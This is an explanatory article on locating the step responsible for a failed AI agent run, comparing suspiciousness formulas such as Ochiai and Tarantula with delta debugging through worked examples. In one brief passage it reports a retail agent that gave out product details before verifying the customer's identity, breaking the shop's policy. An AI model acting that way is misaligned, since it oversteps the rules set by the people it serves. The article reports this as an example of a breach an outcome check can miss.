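# Locating the step responsible for a failed AI agent run: suspiciousness scores, delta debugging and replay

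## Agent runs, failed runs and the step held responsible

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses what to do next, such as searching the web, running a command, editing a file, handing part of the work to another agent, or stopping to answer. Agents now work on tasks that need dozens or hundreds of these actions. When an agent ends with a wrong result, its developers have to find the action that went wrong, which researchers call failure attribution.

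Programmers faced a similar problem long before agents existed, and two of their methods are natural candidates for solving it. Spectrum-based fault localization compares a program's failed executions with its successful ones and looks for parts of the program that appear mostly in the failures. Delta debugging takes a single failing case and removes pieces of it as long as the failure persists. How much either method can help with agents depends on what an agent's execution consists of and on what "the action that went wrong" means, which is not fully settled.

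### What happens in a run

A run is one execution of an agent, or of a team of agents, on a task. The software around the model sends it the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with some reasoning in ordinary language and, usually, a tool call, which is a structured request such as "search for these words" or "divide this number by that one". The software carries out the call, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back to the model. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit.

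In a team, each agent has its own role, instructions and tools, and the agents send one another messages. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, distinguish teams that work by conversation, teams that follow a set workflow, and teams in which a central orchestrator plans and delegates. Agents often delegate to subagents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a pattern in which a lead agent starts several subagents in parallel, and each one searches on its own and returns only a summary of its findings. The lead agent therefore never sees most of what a subagent read. If a summary leaves out something important, the lead agent and any later agents may be unable to notice.

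A run's trajectory is the recorded sequence of its messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results, and a step is one entry in it. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write that a step contains the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes, and what the environment sends back. They note that the trajectories of agents fixing software issues often exceed 40 steps, and that a long task can take more than a hundred thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), most of them irrelevant to any one failure.

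What counts as one step depends partly on how a run is recorded. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, collected failed runs from several systems. Runs of an incident-response system had a median of three steps, each containing about eight substeps, while runs of a web-browsing team of agents had a median of 33 steps. Identifying the responsible step is easier when there are only three to choose from.

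In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 failed runs whose logs included the agents' outputs but not the prompts and context the agents had received. They concluded that in at least 21% of these runs, a developer could not reliably tell from the log what had caused the failure.

### The outcome check

The outcome check is the test that labels a run as failed or successful. It can be a suite of software tests, a comparison with a known answer, a database query, or another language model with a list of criteria. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that finishes by telling the user it has booked a flight. The check should look for the reservation in the database, because the agent's message doesn't prove that the reservation exists.

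Comparing runs and altering a run both start from this label, so neither can find misbehaviour that the check does not detect. In one retail run that Barke and colleagues annotated, the agent broke the shop's policy at step 3 by giving out product details before verifying the customer's identity, then miscounted the T-shirts on offer at step 7. The annotators blamed the miscount because it made the final answer wrong. An owner who cared more about the policy breach would need a check that tests for it. If the check tested only the number, a run that skipped verification but counted correctly would be labelled a success, and any comparison of runs would treat the breach as harmless.

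Checks also fail runs that should have passed. Anthropic describes a coding benchmark in which some tests expected a script at a file path the task never mentioned, and a flight-booking task that its model "failed" by finding a loophole that served the customer better. Such runs have no faulty step to find. When an agent fails all of many attempts at a task, Anthropic advises suspecting the task or the check before the agent.

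### Fault, spread and visible failure

An ordinary program often stops with an error message close to the place where it went wrong, but an agent can carry on after a mistake. Huo and colleagues describe a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it. The fault, which is the wrong step, is distinct from its spread through later steps and from the visible failure, or symptom. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives typical cases from programming, in which a failing test is the symptom and a misread file or wrong diagnosis some steps earlier is the cause.

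The steps between an early mistake and the failure are hard to judge from the log. Once the mistake has corrupted the agent's information, later steps can be sensible responses to that information and still carry the error forward (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, *FALAT*, 2026). Blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause", according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) therefore instructs the language model that diagnoses the failure to choose the earlier step if a later one only repeats or amplifies its mistake.

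Holding a step responsible for a failed run requires showing more than that the step was wrong, because agents often make mistakes and recover from them. Barke and colleagues marked 295 separate failures in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team with a web browser, a file reader and a coder under one orchestrator. That is nearly seven per run. When Shen and colleagues mixed ten successful runs in with failed ones, two recent language models each found a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs.

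### Which step is responsible?

An invented task helps compare the answers. A user asks how many people a day, on average, visited a museum in 2019. The museum had 730,000 visitors that year, so the right answer is 2,000. The team has a planner, a search subagent, a calculator tool and a writer. The planner accepts whatever total the subagent reports, and neither the calculator nor the writer can search. The table shows one failed run. Its last column gives a made-up chance, after each step, that the team would still succeed if it carried on from there. Before step 1 the chance is 0.40.

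| Step | Who acts | What happens | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the 2019 total and plans to divide it by 365 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Search subagent | Searches for the museum's visitor numbers without the year; the page leads with 1,095,000 for 2024 and lists 2019 further down | 0.25 |
| 3 | Search subagent | Settles on 1,095,000 | 0.05 |
| 4 | Search subagent | Reports "1,095,000 visitors" to the planner, with no year and no source | 0 |
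| 5 | Planner | Has the calculator divide by 52 instead of 365 | 0 |
| 6 | Writer | Answers that about 21,058 people a day visited in 2019 | 0 |

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistaken action whose correction would make the run succeed, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones assumed to follow correctly. If a run has several decisive errors, they hold the earliest responsible, which here is step 2. Correcting step 3 or step 4 would also have saved the run. All three steps could count under the looser rule in *CausalFlow* (2026), which holds a step responsible if at least one tried replacement turns failure into success.

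**The first unrecoverable failure** is Barke and colleagues' term for the responsible step. Chen and colleagues define it more precisely as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. In the museum run that is step 4, because until then the subagent could still have read down the page, and afterwards the team had only a bare number. The two groups may not mean quite the same thing, though. Barke and colleagues asked their annotators to find the earliest failure from which the agent *does not* recover. Taken literally, that is step 2.

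**The step where the chance of success falls most.** Shen and colleagues look for the largest drop in the probability that the agent will succeed, given its current state. Here, that drop is at step 3, from 0.25 to 0.05. They also allow dividing the blame among several steps in proportion to their drops.

**The smallest set of steps whose repair restores success.** Rafi and colleagues let later steps adapt to a correction, but their definition doesn't guarantee that unrelated mistakes disappear. Suppose that the planner would divide any total it received by 52. The team would answer about 14,038 if only the search were corrected and 3,000 if only the division were. Neither correction is enough alone, so the smallest sufficient set has two members, step 5 and any one of steps 2, 3 and 4.

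So one six-step run yields three different single steps and a pair. The same thing happens with real trajectories. Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' collection of annotated failures, contains a Magentic-One run that failed to extract information from some documents. Its annotators blamed step 3, where the browsing agent could not access the documents, but Barke and colleagues blamed step 33. They judged that the orchestrator had recovered from the early problem by switching to the file-reading agent, which downloaded a file and then tried to open it at a path that did not exist.

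Chen and colleagues also consider each agent's assigned role. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to verify facts, lets it through, they blame the verifier, because the run was recoverable until the verifier failed to do its job. Under a strict reading of the earliest-correction rule, the agent that invented the fact would be responsible. Which answer is more useful depends on how it will be used. A developer about to rewrite the search subagent's instructions needs to know about step 2 of the museum run, while step 3 or step 4 is more useful to a developer who wants to abandon hopeless runs early.

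People also disagree about what a correct run would have looked like. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently annotate 289 logs and found that they disagreed on the responsible step in up to about 60% of cases. In their illustration, one analyst expects the team to search the web first and another accepts writing code first, so the two fault different steps. Kim and colleagues conclude that several answers can be valid at once. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) likewise finds no unified definition in the literature.

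The decisive error has nevertheless remained a common target. *ReCast* (2026) uses the earliest decisive error as the single correct answer for each failed run, though it cautions that other steps may also contain errors. This convention is convenient, but the disagreements behind it also affect the accuracy figures based on it.

### Ten runs of the same task

Language models generate text partly at random, so the museum team will not do the same thing every time. Suppose it attempts the task ten times, failing in six runs (F1 to F6) and succeeding in four (S1 to S4). The table shows which of three actions occurred in each run. Here, an element is an action whose presence is tracked from run to run.

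| Element | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | x | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Search without the year | x | x | x | x | x | | x | | | | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Repeat the search | x | x | x | x | | | | | | | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

The fault is the search without the year. In F1 to F4 the subagent saw that the page led with the wrong year, sent the same query again, got the same page and gave up. The repeated search is a result of that fault. F5 is the run traced above. In F6 the search was fine, but the writer misplaced a decimal point. In S1 the subagent also left out the year but happened to read down to the right row.

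Planning occurs in every failed run, but this doesn't help a debugger find the fault because planning also occurs in every successful run. It is harder to distinguish the fault from its symptom, the repeated search. The fault occurs in more of the failed runs than the repeated search does, but it also occurs in one successful run, while the repeated search occurs in none.

One way to look for the fault is to compare many runs, as spectrum-based fault localization does with programs. This method scores each element by how strongly it is associated with failure, and the investigator inspects the highest-scoring elements first. It needs both failed and successful runs, and a rule for deciding when differently worded queries in two runs count as the same element.

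The other way is to alter one run, such as F1, by removing or replacing part of it, then let the team continue and see whether the outcome changes. Delta debugging does this by removing parts systematically. With agents, a success after a change may be luck, since this team succeeds four times in ten with no change at all. Reducing the model's randomness does not remove this problem. When Luan and colleagues restarted 536 failed runs from the beginning, with the model set to favour its most probable next word, the original failure recurred in only 67.97% of the attempts.

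## Suspiciousness scores from failed and successful runs

Spectrum-based fault localization turns a table like the one for the ten museum runs into a ranked list of possible causes of failure. Researchers developed it for ordinary software, where the runs are tests and the elements are usually statements or methods. It needs only a record of which elements each test executed and whether the test passed, so it requires no understanding of the code.

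### From test results to a ranked list

The procedure starts with a set of tests, at least one of which fails. As the tests run, a tool records which elements each one executes. This record is the coverage matrix, with one row per element, one column per test, and a mark wherever the test executed the element. The matrix and the pass or fail outcome of each test together form the spectrum. The common version records only whether a test executed an element, not how often.

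Four counts then summarise each element's row:

- *ef*: failed runs in which the element occurs
- *nf*: failed runs in which it does not occur
- *es*: successful runs in which it occurs
- *ns*: successful runs in which it does not occur

(Many papers write *p*, for "passed", instead of *s*.) A formula converts the counts into suspiciousness scores, which are used to rank the elements. *FDG* (2021) gives the usual rationale that an element is more suspicious the more its execution correlates with failing tests and the less it correlates with passing ones.

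Yoo, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *No Pot of Gold at the End of Program Spectrum Rainbow*, illustrate this with a program of nine statements and three tests, two of which fail. The faulty statement, number 7, runs in both failing tests but not in the passing one, so the Tarantula formula scores it 1.0. Statement 9 runs in all three tests and scores 0.5. Statements 6 and 8 each run in one failing test and the passing one, and score 0.33. Statements 1 to 5 run only in the passing test and score 0. Ranking the statements by score lets a developer look at the fault first, instead of reaching it seventh by reading from the top.

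### Six formulas

There are dozens of formulas, and the table gives six common ones. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) discusses most of these six at length. *F* is the number of failed runs (*ef* + *nf*), and *S* is the number of successful runs (*es* + *ns*).

| Formula | Suspiciousness score |
|---|---|
| Tarantula | (*ef*/*F*) / (*ef*/*F* + *es*/*S*) |
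| Ochiai | *ef* / √(*F* × (*ef* + *es*)) |
| Jaccard | *ef* / (*F* + *es*) |
| DStar, with exponent 2 | *ef*² / (*nf* + *es*) |
| Kulczynski2 | ½ × (*ef*/*F* + *ef*/(*ef* + *es*)) |
| Op2 | *ef* − *es*/(*S* + 1) |

Tarantula began as a way of colouring suspicious statements on a screen. It compares how common an element is among failed runs with how common it is among successful ones. An element that appears in no successful run gets the maximum score of 1, even if it appears in only one failed run.

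Ochiai and Kulczynski2 both combine the share of failed runs that contain the element, *ef*/*F*, with the share of runs containing the element that failed, *ef*/(*ef* + *es*). Kulczynski2 takes the ordinary average of the two fractions. Ochiai takes their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is lower than the average when the fractions differ. Ochiai therefore favours an element with two fairly high fractions over an element with one very high fraction and one low one.

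Jaccard, a measure from botany, is the share of runs that both failed and contain the element, out of all runs that failed or contain it. DStar raises the number of failed runs containing the element to an adjustable power, then divides by the number of failed runs without it plus successful runs with it. A larger exponent gives more weight to occurring in many failed runs. Op2 (Yoo and colleagues call it Naish2) gives this the most weight. It starts with the number of failed runs containing the element and subtracts an amount for successful runs containing it. That amount is always less than 1, so successful runs only affect the order of elements that occur in equally many failed runs.

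### Scoring the museum runs

In the ten museum runs, the fault is the search without the year and the repeated search is a symptom of it. The six formulas give these scores:

| Element | *ef* | *nf* | *es* | *ns* | Tarantula | Ochiai | Jaccard | DStar | Kulczynski2 | Op2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 9.0 | 0.80 | 5.2 |
| Search without the year | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 12.5 | 0.83 | 4.8 |
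| Repeat the search | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 8.0 | 0.83 | 4.0 |

Ochiai, Jaccard and DStar rank the fault first. Tarantula ranks the symptom first, Kulczynski2 gives the fault and the symptom the same score, and Op2 ranks the harmless plan first. Only the order of the scores within a column matters, and they are not probabilities.

Kulczynski2 ties the two searches because it takes the ordinary average of two fractions, while Ochiai takes their geometric mean. For the faulty search, both fractions are 5/6. For the repeated search, they are 2/3 and 1, which have the same ordinary average, 5/6, but a lower geometric mean, 0.82.

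Ochiai correctly ranks the fault first here, but one more run that succeeded despite the fault would move it to last place. If the subagent had also left out the year in S2 and again happened to read down to the right row, the fault's Ochiai score would drop from 0.833 to 0.772, below the repeated search at 0.816 and slightly below the plan at 0.775.

Largely regardless of the formula, a symptom close to the failure can predict it better than the mistake that caused it. After the faulty search, the team can still recover, as it did in S1. The subagent repeats the search only in runs where the mistake has already misled it, so the symptom's row leaves out the runs that recovered early. De Souza and colleagues describe the same effect in ordinary code. A correct statement in an error-handling block can get a high score because only failing runs reach it, and a faulty statement in a program's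 main class can get a low score because every run executes it.

### What the method assumes

Each row of the coverage matrix must represent the same thing in every column. In a program, statement 7 is the same statement in every test, but an agent may word equivalent searches differently from one run to the next. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the method to teams of agents, therefore uses a language model to group equivalent actions before scoring them.

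Their worked example is a real case similar to the museum task. Magentic-One had to find the volume of a fish bag in a University of Leicester paper. It searched with an inaccurate description at step 3, tried again at step 21 and failed both times. Failed reruns often contained the bad search, while successful ones typically used a better one. Ge and colleagues want to identify both searches because both led to the same wrong results. If the museum table likewise merged the faulty search and its repetition into one element, the symptom would no longer be scored separately from the fault.

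Yoo and colleagues also assume that the same test input always produces the same spectrum, and they exclude faults that show up only at random. In ordinary testing, runs differ because their inputs differ. The museum runs share a single task, so they differ only because of the randomness that the theory excludes. Without it, every column would be the same and there would be nothing to compare.

The method also needs a reliable outcome check, at least one failed and one successful run, and some variation in what the runs execute. Omissions are especially hard to detect, because a missing line of code has no row in the matrix. De Souza and colleagues cite a study in which 30% of the real faults in a collection of Java bugs involved omitted code. The museum fault is also an omission, and it appears in the table only because "search without the year" is listed as a separate element. If the table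 had a single element called "search", its row would have a mark in all ten columns.

### Ties, lucky successes and several faults

Elements that occur in exactly the same runs get the same score from every formula. If the museum table also had a row for the planner's request to the search subagent, which occurs in all ten runs like the plan, the two would tie. Only a run that contained one but not the other could separate them. Kulczynski2 also gives the faulty search and its repetition the same score, but their counts differ, and Ochiai gives them different scores.

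Ties are common in programs because a test that enters a block of code usually executes all of it. *Method Calls Frequency-Based Tie-Breaking Strategy For Software Fault Localization* (2021) gives a small example in which each of five formulas assigns several methods the same score. A developer may have to inspect the whole tied group, so studies often report a best case, with the fault first in its group, and a worst case, with the fault last. In the software experiments of *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026), the size of the fault's tie group was the strongest single predictor of whether the fault could be located, with a correlation of 0.56. Using the program's dependence structure to break ties hardly improved Ochiai's results.

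Faulty code can also run without causing a failure, as it did in S1. Testers call this coincidental correctness. If the subagent had included the year in that run, the faulty search would have had a Tarantula score of 1.00, tying with its symptom, instead of 0.77. According to de Souza and colleagues, such cases are common in software, and some researchers group similar tests to find and discount them.

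Several faults at once cause a different problem. The writer's misplaced decimal point occurred only in F6. If it were added as a fourth element, Tarantula would score it 1.00, the same as the repeated search, but Ochiai would score it only 0.41 because it accounts for only one of the six failures. Ochiai would rank it last until someone fixed the search and ran the team again.

Faults in programs can also hide or expose one another. Two studies that de Souza and colleagues review found this in 67% and 80% of the programs examined. In the second study, extra faults made finding one fault only about 2% harder, but the rest became harder to find as the number of faults grew. One response is to group similar failed runs and score each group separately against the successful runs. The museum team would then score F6 separately from the five runs with a bad search.

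### When no run succeeds

An agent may fail a hard task on every attempt. Both *es* and *ns* are then zero, and the formulas have no successful runs to compare with the failed ones.

When there are no successful runs, Tarantula is undefined because the share of successful runs that contain an element is zero divided by zero. If a programmer sets that share to zero, every element that occurs in any failed run scores 1. Kulczynski2 becomes ½ × (*ef*/*F* + 1), Ochiai becomes √(*ef*/*F*), Jaccard becomes *ef*/*F* and Op2 becomes *ef*, so all four rank elements by how many failed runs they occur in. DStar becomes *ef*²/*nf*, which gives the same order, but its score for an element that occurs in every failed run is undefined unless the programmer treats it as infinite.

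Given only the failed runs F1 to F6, these five formulas would rank the plan first, the faulty search second and the repeated search third. The fault ranks above its symptom because it recurs more often, but any action the team performs on every attempt would also rank above the symptom for the same reason. Only the successful runs show that planning is harmless.

### Why no formula is best everywhere

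Researchers have compared the formulas mathematically as well as by experiment. Yoo and colleagues build on an analysis of 30 formulas by Xie and others, in which one formula is better than another if it never ranks the fault lower, whatever the program, the tests and the fault. The analysis assumes that the program has a single fault. Every failed run must therefore have executed that fault, so an element missing from even one failed run cannot be the faulty one.

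Yoo and colleagues call a formula maximal if no other formula is strictly better than it. They prove that a formula is maximal exactly when every element that occurs in all failed runs scores higher than every element that is missing from at least one. Op2 meets this condition because it always subtracts less than 1, but the other five formulas in the table do not. If F6 is left out, for instance, the bad search causes every remaining failure. The repeated search is missing from F5, so it cannot be the single fault, yet all five formulas rank it above the plan.

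Maximal formulas can differ in how they rank elements that occur in every failed run. Op2 gives higher scores to those that occur in fewer successful runs, while Binary, another maximal formula, gives them all the same score. Suppose a fault and a correct statement both occur in every failed run. If the fault also occurs in three successful runs and the correct statement in only one, Op2 ranks the correct statement higher, while Binary ties them, and the tie-break may put the fault first. With those numbers reversed, Op2 ranks the fault first and Binary may not. Yoo and colleagues show that for any two maximal formulas that order these elements differently, each ranks the fault higher than the other does in some cases. No formula is therefore at least as good as all others in every case.

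*A Bayesian Framework for Automated Debugging* (2022) derives the same formulas from probability. It assumes that a test which executes the fault fails with some probability *p*, and that a test which doesn't execute it never fails. If an element is the fault, the observed results have probability *p*^*F* × (1 − *p*)^*es* when the element occurs in every failure, and zero otherwise. For any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, among elements that occur in every failure, those in fewer successful runs give a higher probability, so they rank higher, as they do under Op2. As *p* approaches 0, (1 − *p*)^*es* approaches 1 for every element, and the ranking becomes Binary's.

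This also explains Op2's odd result for the museum. F6 failed although its search was fine, so the single-fault assumption rules out the faulty search and leaves only the plan among the three elements. Without F6, Op2 ranks the faulty search first at 4.8, followed by the plan at 4.2 and the repeated search at 4.0.

Experiments have not settled which kind of formula to prefer. *Theory and practice, do they match?* (Le, Thung and Lo, 2013) tested five of the theoretically best formulas on 199 faulty versions of ten programs. Ochiai did better than all five, in three cases by a statistically significant margin, and the researchers attribute this to an assumption of the theory that often fails in practice. But *Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021) compared 18 formulas on 369 errors and found that those designed for a single bug did best as a family. Op2 is risky for a team of agents that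 can fail the same task in several unrelated ways, because one failure with a different cause is enough to rank the main fault below every routine action.

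## Delta debugging: removing parts while the failure persists

Delta debugging needs only one failing case and an automatic test, which it reruns after each removal to check whether the failure persists. Each removal is therefore an experiment, whereas a suspiciousness score shows only that an element tends to accompany failure.

Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, used delta debugging on an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. After 57 tests a single line remained, and further cutting showed that the tag `<SELECT>` was enough to cause the crash.

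### The ddmin algorithm

The ddmin algorithm starts with a set of items that produces the failure. The items can be characters, lines, mouse clicks or anything else that can be left out. A test "fails" if the failure persists, so a failing test means the search has made progress.

1. Split the current set into *n* parts of about equal size, starting with *n* = 2.
2. Test each part on its own. If one fails, keep only that part and return to step 1 with *n* = 2.
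3. Otherwise, test each part's complement, which is everything except that part. If a complement fails, keep it and return to step 1 with *n* reduced by one, but never below 2.
4. If nothing has failed, double *n*, up to one item per part, and return to step 1.
5. Stop when the parts are single items and no part or complement fails.

Reducing *n* by one in step 3 keeps the parts the same size, so the algorithm can continue removing parts of that size instead of starting again from halves.

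Suppose an agent answers the museum question from eight items in its context, the text it receives with the request. Item 3 is the web page that lists the wrong year's total first. Item 6 is an instruction to use the first total on any page. Together they make the agent answer 3,000 visitors a day instead of 2,000. If item 6 is removed, the agent reads down to the right row. If item 3 is removed, it replies that it has no figure. The other six items don't affect the answer. The test fails if the agent answers 3,000, and we assume for now that the agent always responds to the same items in the same way.

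A plain binary search keeps whichever half of the items still fails. Here it gets stuck immediately because item 3 is in the first half and item 6 is in the second, so neither half fails on its own. The table shows how ddmin continues, leaving out tests whose results it already has.

| Test | Items kept | Result | What ddmin does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 | Passes | Tests the other half |
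| 2 | 5 6 7 8 | Passes | Splits the set into four parts |
| 3 to 6 | 1 2, then 3 4, then 5 6, then 7 8 | All pass | Tests complements |
| 7 | 3 4 5 6 7 8 | Fails | Drops 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3 4 7 8 | Passes | Tests the next complement |
| 9 | 3 4 5 6 | Fails | Drops 7 and 8, then splits the rest into single items |
| 10 to 13 | 3, then 4, then 5, then 6 | All pass | Tests complements |
| 14 | 4 5 6 | Passes | Tests the next complement |
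| 15 | 3 5 6 | Fails | Drops 4 |
| 16 | 3 6 | Fails | Drops 5 and stops |

The test has to check for the specific failure under investigation. If it counted any answer other than 2,000 as a failure, test 2 would fail because the agent has no figure without the web page. The algorithm would then keep items 5 to 8 and end with item 5 alone, which is unrelated to the mistake. Hildebrandt and Zeller rule this out by assuming that the empty set passes, but an agent with an empty context will usually fail its task.

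Ordinary programs can also switch from one failure to another as their input is reduced. In Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, 1,000 random characters crashed a text formatter. ddmin cut them to two, but those two caused a different crash. When the test also required the crash to happen at the same place in the program, 60 characters remained.

### What the result guarantees

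The result is 1-minimal, meaning that it still produces the failure, but removing any single item makes the failure disappear. This is guaranteed because the algorithm stops only after it has tried removing each remaining item individually and the failure has disappeared every time.

A 1-minimal set may not be the smallest one. Two items, such as an opening bracket and its closing bracket, may be removable together but not separately. Guaranteeing the smallest set could require testing every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added item. There may also be more than one 1-minimal set. The Mozilla page contained several `<SELECT>` tags, and the algorithm returned just one.

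If one item causes the failure regardless of the others, ddmin needs at most 2 log₂ *n* tests, where *n* is now the number of items at the start. In the worst case, it needs *n*² + 3*n*. These limits are 6 and 88 tests for eight items, and about 13 and 10,300 for a hundred. The number of tests depends heavily on how many items the failure needs, because each remaining item requires at least one test. For example, one program crashed on a long enough run of random characters. 494 tests cut one such input to 2,122 characters, but removing just one more character took over 10,000 further tests.

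Removal can also bring back a problem that the original case had already resolved. Zeller and Hildebrandt imagine a program that fails whenever an HTML tag lacks its closing tag. In the input `<A></A><B>`, `<B>` causes the failure, but the algorithm may try `<A>` alone, see a failure and stop there. Similarly, if an agent made a mistake at step 4 and corrected it at step 9, deleting step 9 could make the harmless mistake at step 4 look responsible.

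### Unresolved outcomes

A reduced case may be too damaged for the test to give a meaningful result. For example, half a program usually doesn't compile, so the test can't show whether the original failure persists. Hildebrandt and Zeller therefore allow a third verdict, "unresolved". The ddmin algorithm treats it like a pass and doesn't keep the smaller version.

Too many unresolved tests can leave the input at its original size. The Fuzzing Book's *Reducing Failure-Inducing Inputs* demonstrates this with a program that fails on any input containing a matching pair of brackets. Delta debugging reduces `1 + (2 * 3)` to `()` in 15 tests. When the program first rejects anything that isn't valid arithmetic, all 20 reduced versions are unresolved and the expression doesn't shrink. A shorter valid expression, `(3)`, would still trigger the failure, but reaching it requires several deletions at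 once. The book instead uses the grammar of arithmetic to replace each part of an expression with a smaller valid one.

Agent trajectories have similar dependencies. A tool result makes little sense without its tool call, so a reducer that treats them as separate items will waste tests on records that contain only one of them.

### Finding the result with fewer tests

In the eight-item example, tests 3 to 6 and 10 to 13 each kept a small part and discarded everything else. None failed, and each tested a subset of a set that had already passed. Monotonicity is the property that every subset of a passing set also passes. If it holds, ddmin can skip these eight tests and finish in eight tests instead of 16. Hildebrandt and Zeller suggest this shortcut, but the assumption does not hold in the HTML example, where `<A></A>` passes and `<A>` fails. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic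 Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) instead estimates how far the assumption holds during the search, and skips tests accordingly.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced probabilistic delta debugging (ProbDD), which gives each item a probability of being needed for the failure. It then tries deleting the group with the highest expected number of items removed. Suppose there are eight items, each with a starting probability of 0.25. Deleting *k* of them preserves the failure with probability 0.75^*k*, so the expected number removed is *k* × 0.75^*k*. Groups of three or four give the highest value, 1.27.

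Suppose it deletes four items and the failure disappears. At least one of the four must be needed, so it restores them and raises each one's probability to 0.25 / (1 − 0.75⁴), or 0.37. The best group size is then two. If deleting two of these items also makes the failure disappear, their probability rises to 0.61 and the best size is one. If deleting a single item makes the failure disappear, that item's probability becomes 1. This method takes nine different tests on the example with items 3 and 6 when it works through the items in order.

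In *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that ProbDD's probabilities act essentially as counters of unsuccessful deletions, which determine when to try smaller groups. ProbDD is faster mainly because it skips two kinds of test that rarely help: keeping one small part while deleting everything else, and trying again to delete a part that has already proved necessary. Its random choice of items made no significant difference. A simpler version that replaces the probabilities with counters performed as well on 76 benchmarks.

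ProbDD trades the guarantee of a 1-minimal result for speed. An item that was necessary early in the search may become removable once other items are gone, but ProbDD doesn't retest it.

### Isolating one difference

With a passing case as well as a failing one, the search can narrow the difference between them from both sides. Zeller and Hildebrandt's dd algorithm shrinks the failing case whenever a test fails and enlarges the passing case whenever a test passes. It stops when the remaining difference is 1-minimal, which here means that adding any single item of the difference to the passing case stops it from passing, and removing any one of those items from the failing case stops it from failing.

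In the eight-item example, the passing case starts empty and the failing case has all eight items. Items 1 to 4 pass, so they become the new passing case. Items 1 to 6 fail and become the new failing case. Items 1 to 5 pass, which leaves item 6 as the only difference. This takes three tests instead of 16.

The answer is less complete, however. Item 3 is just as necessary for the failure, but both cases now contain it, so a developer has to notice it there. If the search had started with items 5 to 8 as the passing case, it would have isolated item 3 instead. The algorithm finds one difference that decides the outcome, and the order of the tests can affect which one.

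Isolating a difference can take far fewer tests than minimising the whole input. For a C program that crashed a compiler, ddmin needed 731 tests to minimise the program. The isolating version, dd, needed 59 to find a two-character difference. The program crashed the compiler with `i = i + j + 1` but not with `i = j + 1`. If no test is unresolved, dd needs at most log₂ *n* tests and always isolates a single item. With many unresolved tests, its worst case is as bad as ddmin's.

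### From inputs to the moment of error

An input that causes a failure doesn't show where the program went wrong. In *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, Cleve and Zeller (2005) therefore apply the isolating algorithm to a program's state, the values of its variables at a given moment. They stop a passing run and a failing run at the same point, copy some of the failing run's values into the passing run, and let it continue. If the passing run now fails in the same way, the copied values include a cause of the failure.

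Their small example is a program that sorts numbers. Given 9, 8 and 7, it correctly prints 7, 8 and 9, but given 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. Near the start of the sorting function, the two runs differ in 12 values. Copying six of these from the failing run into the passing run changes nothing, so the search continues with the other six and ends with one variable, `a[2]`, the third cell of the array. Changing it from 7 to 0 in the passing run makes the program print 0, 8 and 9.

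The zero in `a[2]` is a cause of the failure, but it isn't an error. The failing run has only two numbers to sort, so the third cell should have no effect. The defect is in line 35, which gives the sorting function a size that is one too large, so the function sorts the zero along with the two numbers.

To find that line, Cleve and Zeller also compare different moments in the run. At the start, the variable that determines the outcome is `argc`, which holds the number of arguments plus one for the program's own name. Just before the wrong output, it is `a[0]`, the first element of the array, so the cause must have moved from one variable to another in between. The algorithm examines a moment between the two, finds that the cause there is `a[2]`, and repeats the search within each interval whose two ends have different causes.

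A cause transition is a point where one variable stops being the cause of the failure and another takes over. This run has three: from `argc` to `a[2]` in lines 32 to 35, from `a[2]` to a temporary variable in line 17, and from that variable to `a[0]` in line 21. A programmer could interrupt the chain at any of them, but only the first contains the defect. Cause transitions are therefore only candidates for the faulty step, and how accurately they locate it has to be measured separately.

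This is the closest delta debugging comes to finding a decisive error. In the museum run, the cause might pass from the missing year in the search query at step 2 to the figure 1,095,000 at step 3. A developer could then see where the error started and how it spread.

The method is slow, though. Finding *m* transitions among *n* program steps takes roughly *m* log *n* uses of delta debugging, and diagnosing the compiler crash took about 12 hours. The two runs must also reach comparable points. In the compiler, the faulty call ran only in the failing case, so there was no passing state to compare it with, and the nearest transition was at a later `return` statement. Agent runs are even harder to match because their states are mostly text, and the wording differs throughout.

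Mixing two states can also produce behaviour found in neither run. When Cleve and Zeller copied only `argc` at one point in the sorting program, it took a path that neither original run had taken. *Comparative Causality* (2013) addresses a related problem by executing programs in a way that keeps the replaced values from getting entangled with the original state.

### Shortening recorded user sessions

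The closest software precedent for shortening an agent's trajectory is shortening a recorded session with a graphical program. Hildebrandt and Zeller recorded 95 key presses, mouse movements and clicks that ended in a Mozilla crash. ddmin took 82 test runs and 21 minutes to reduce them to three: pressing Alt and P to open the print dialog, then pressing and releasing the mouse button on "Print".

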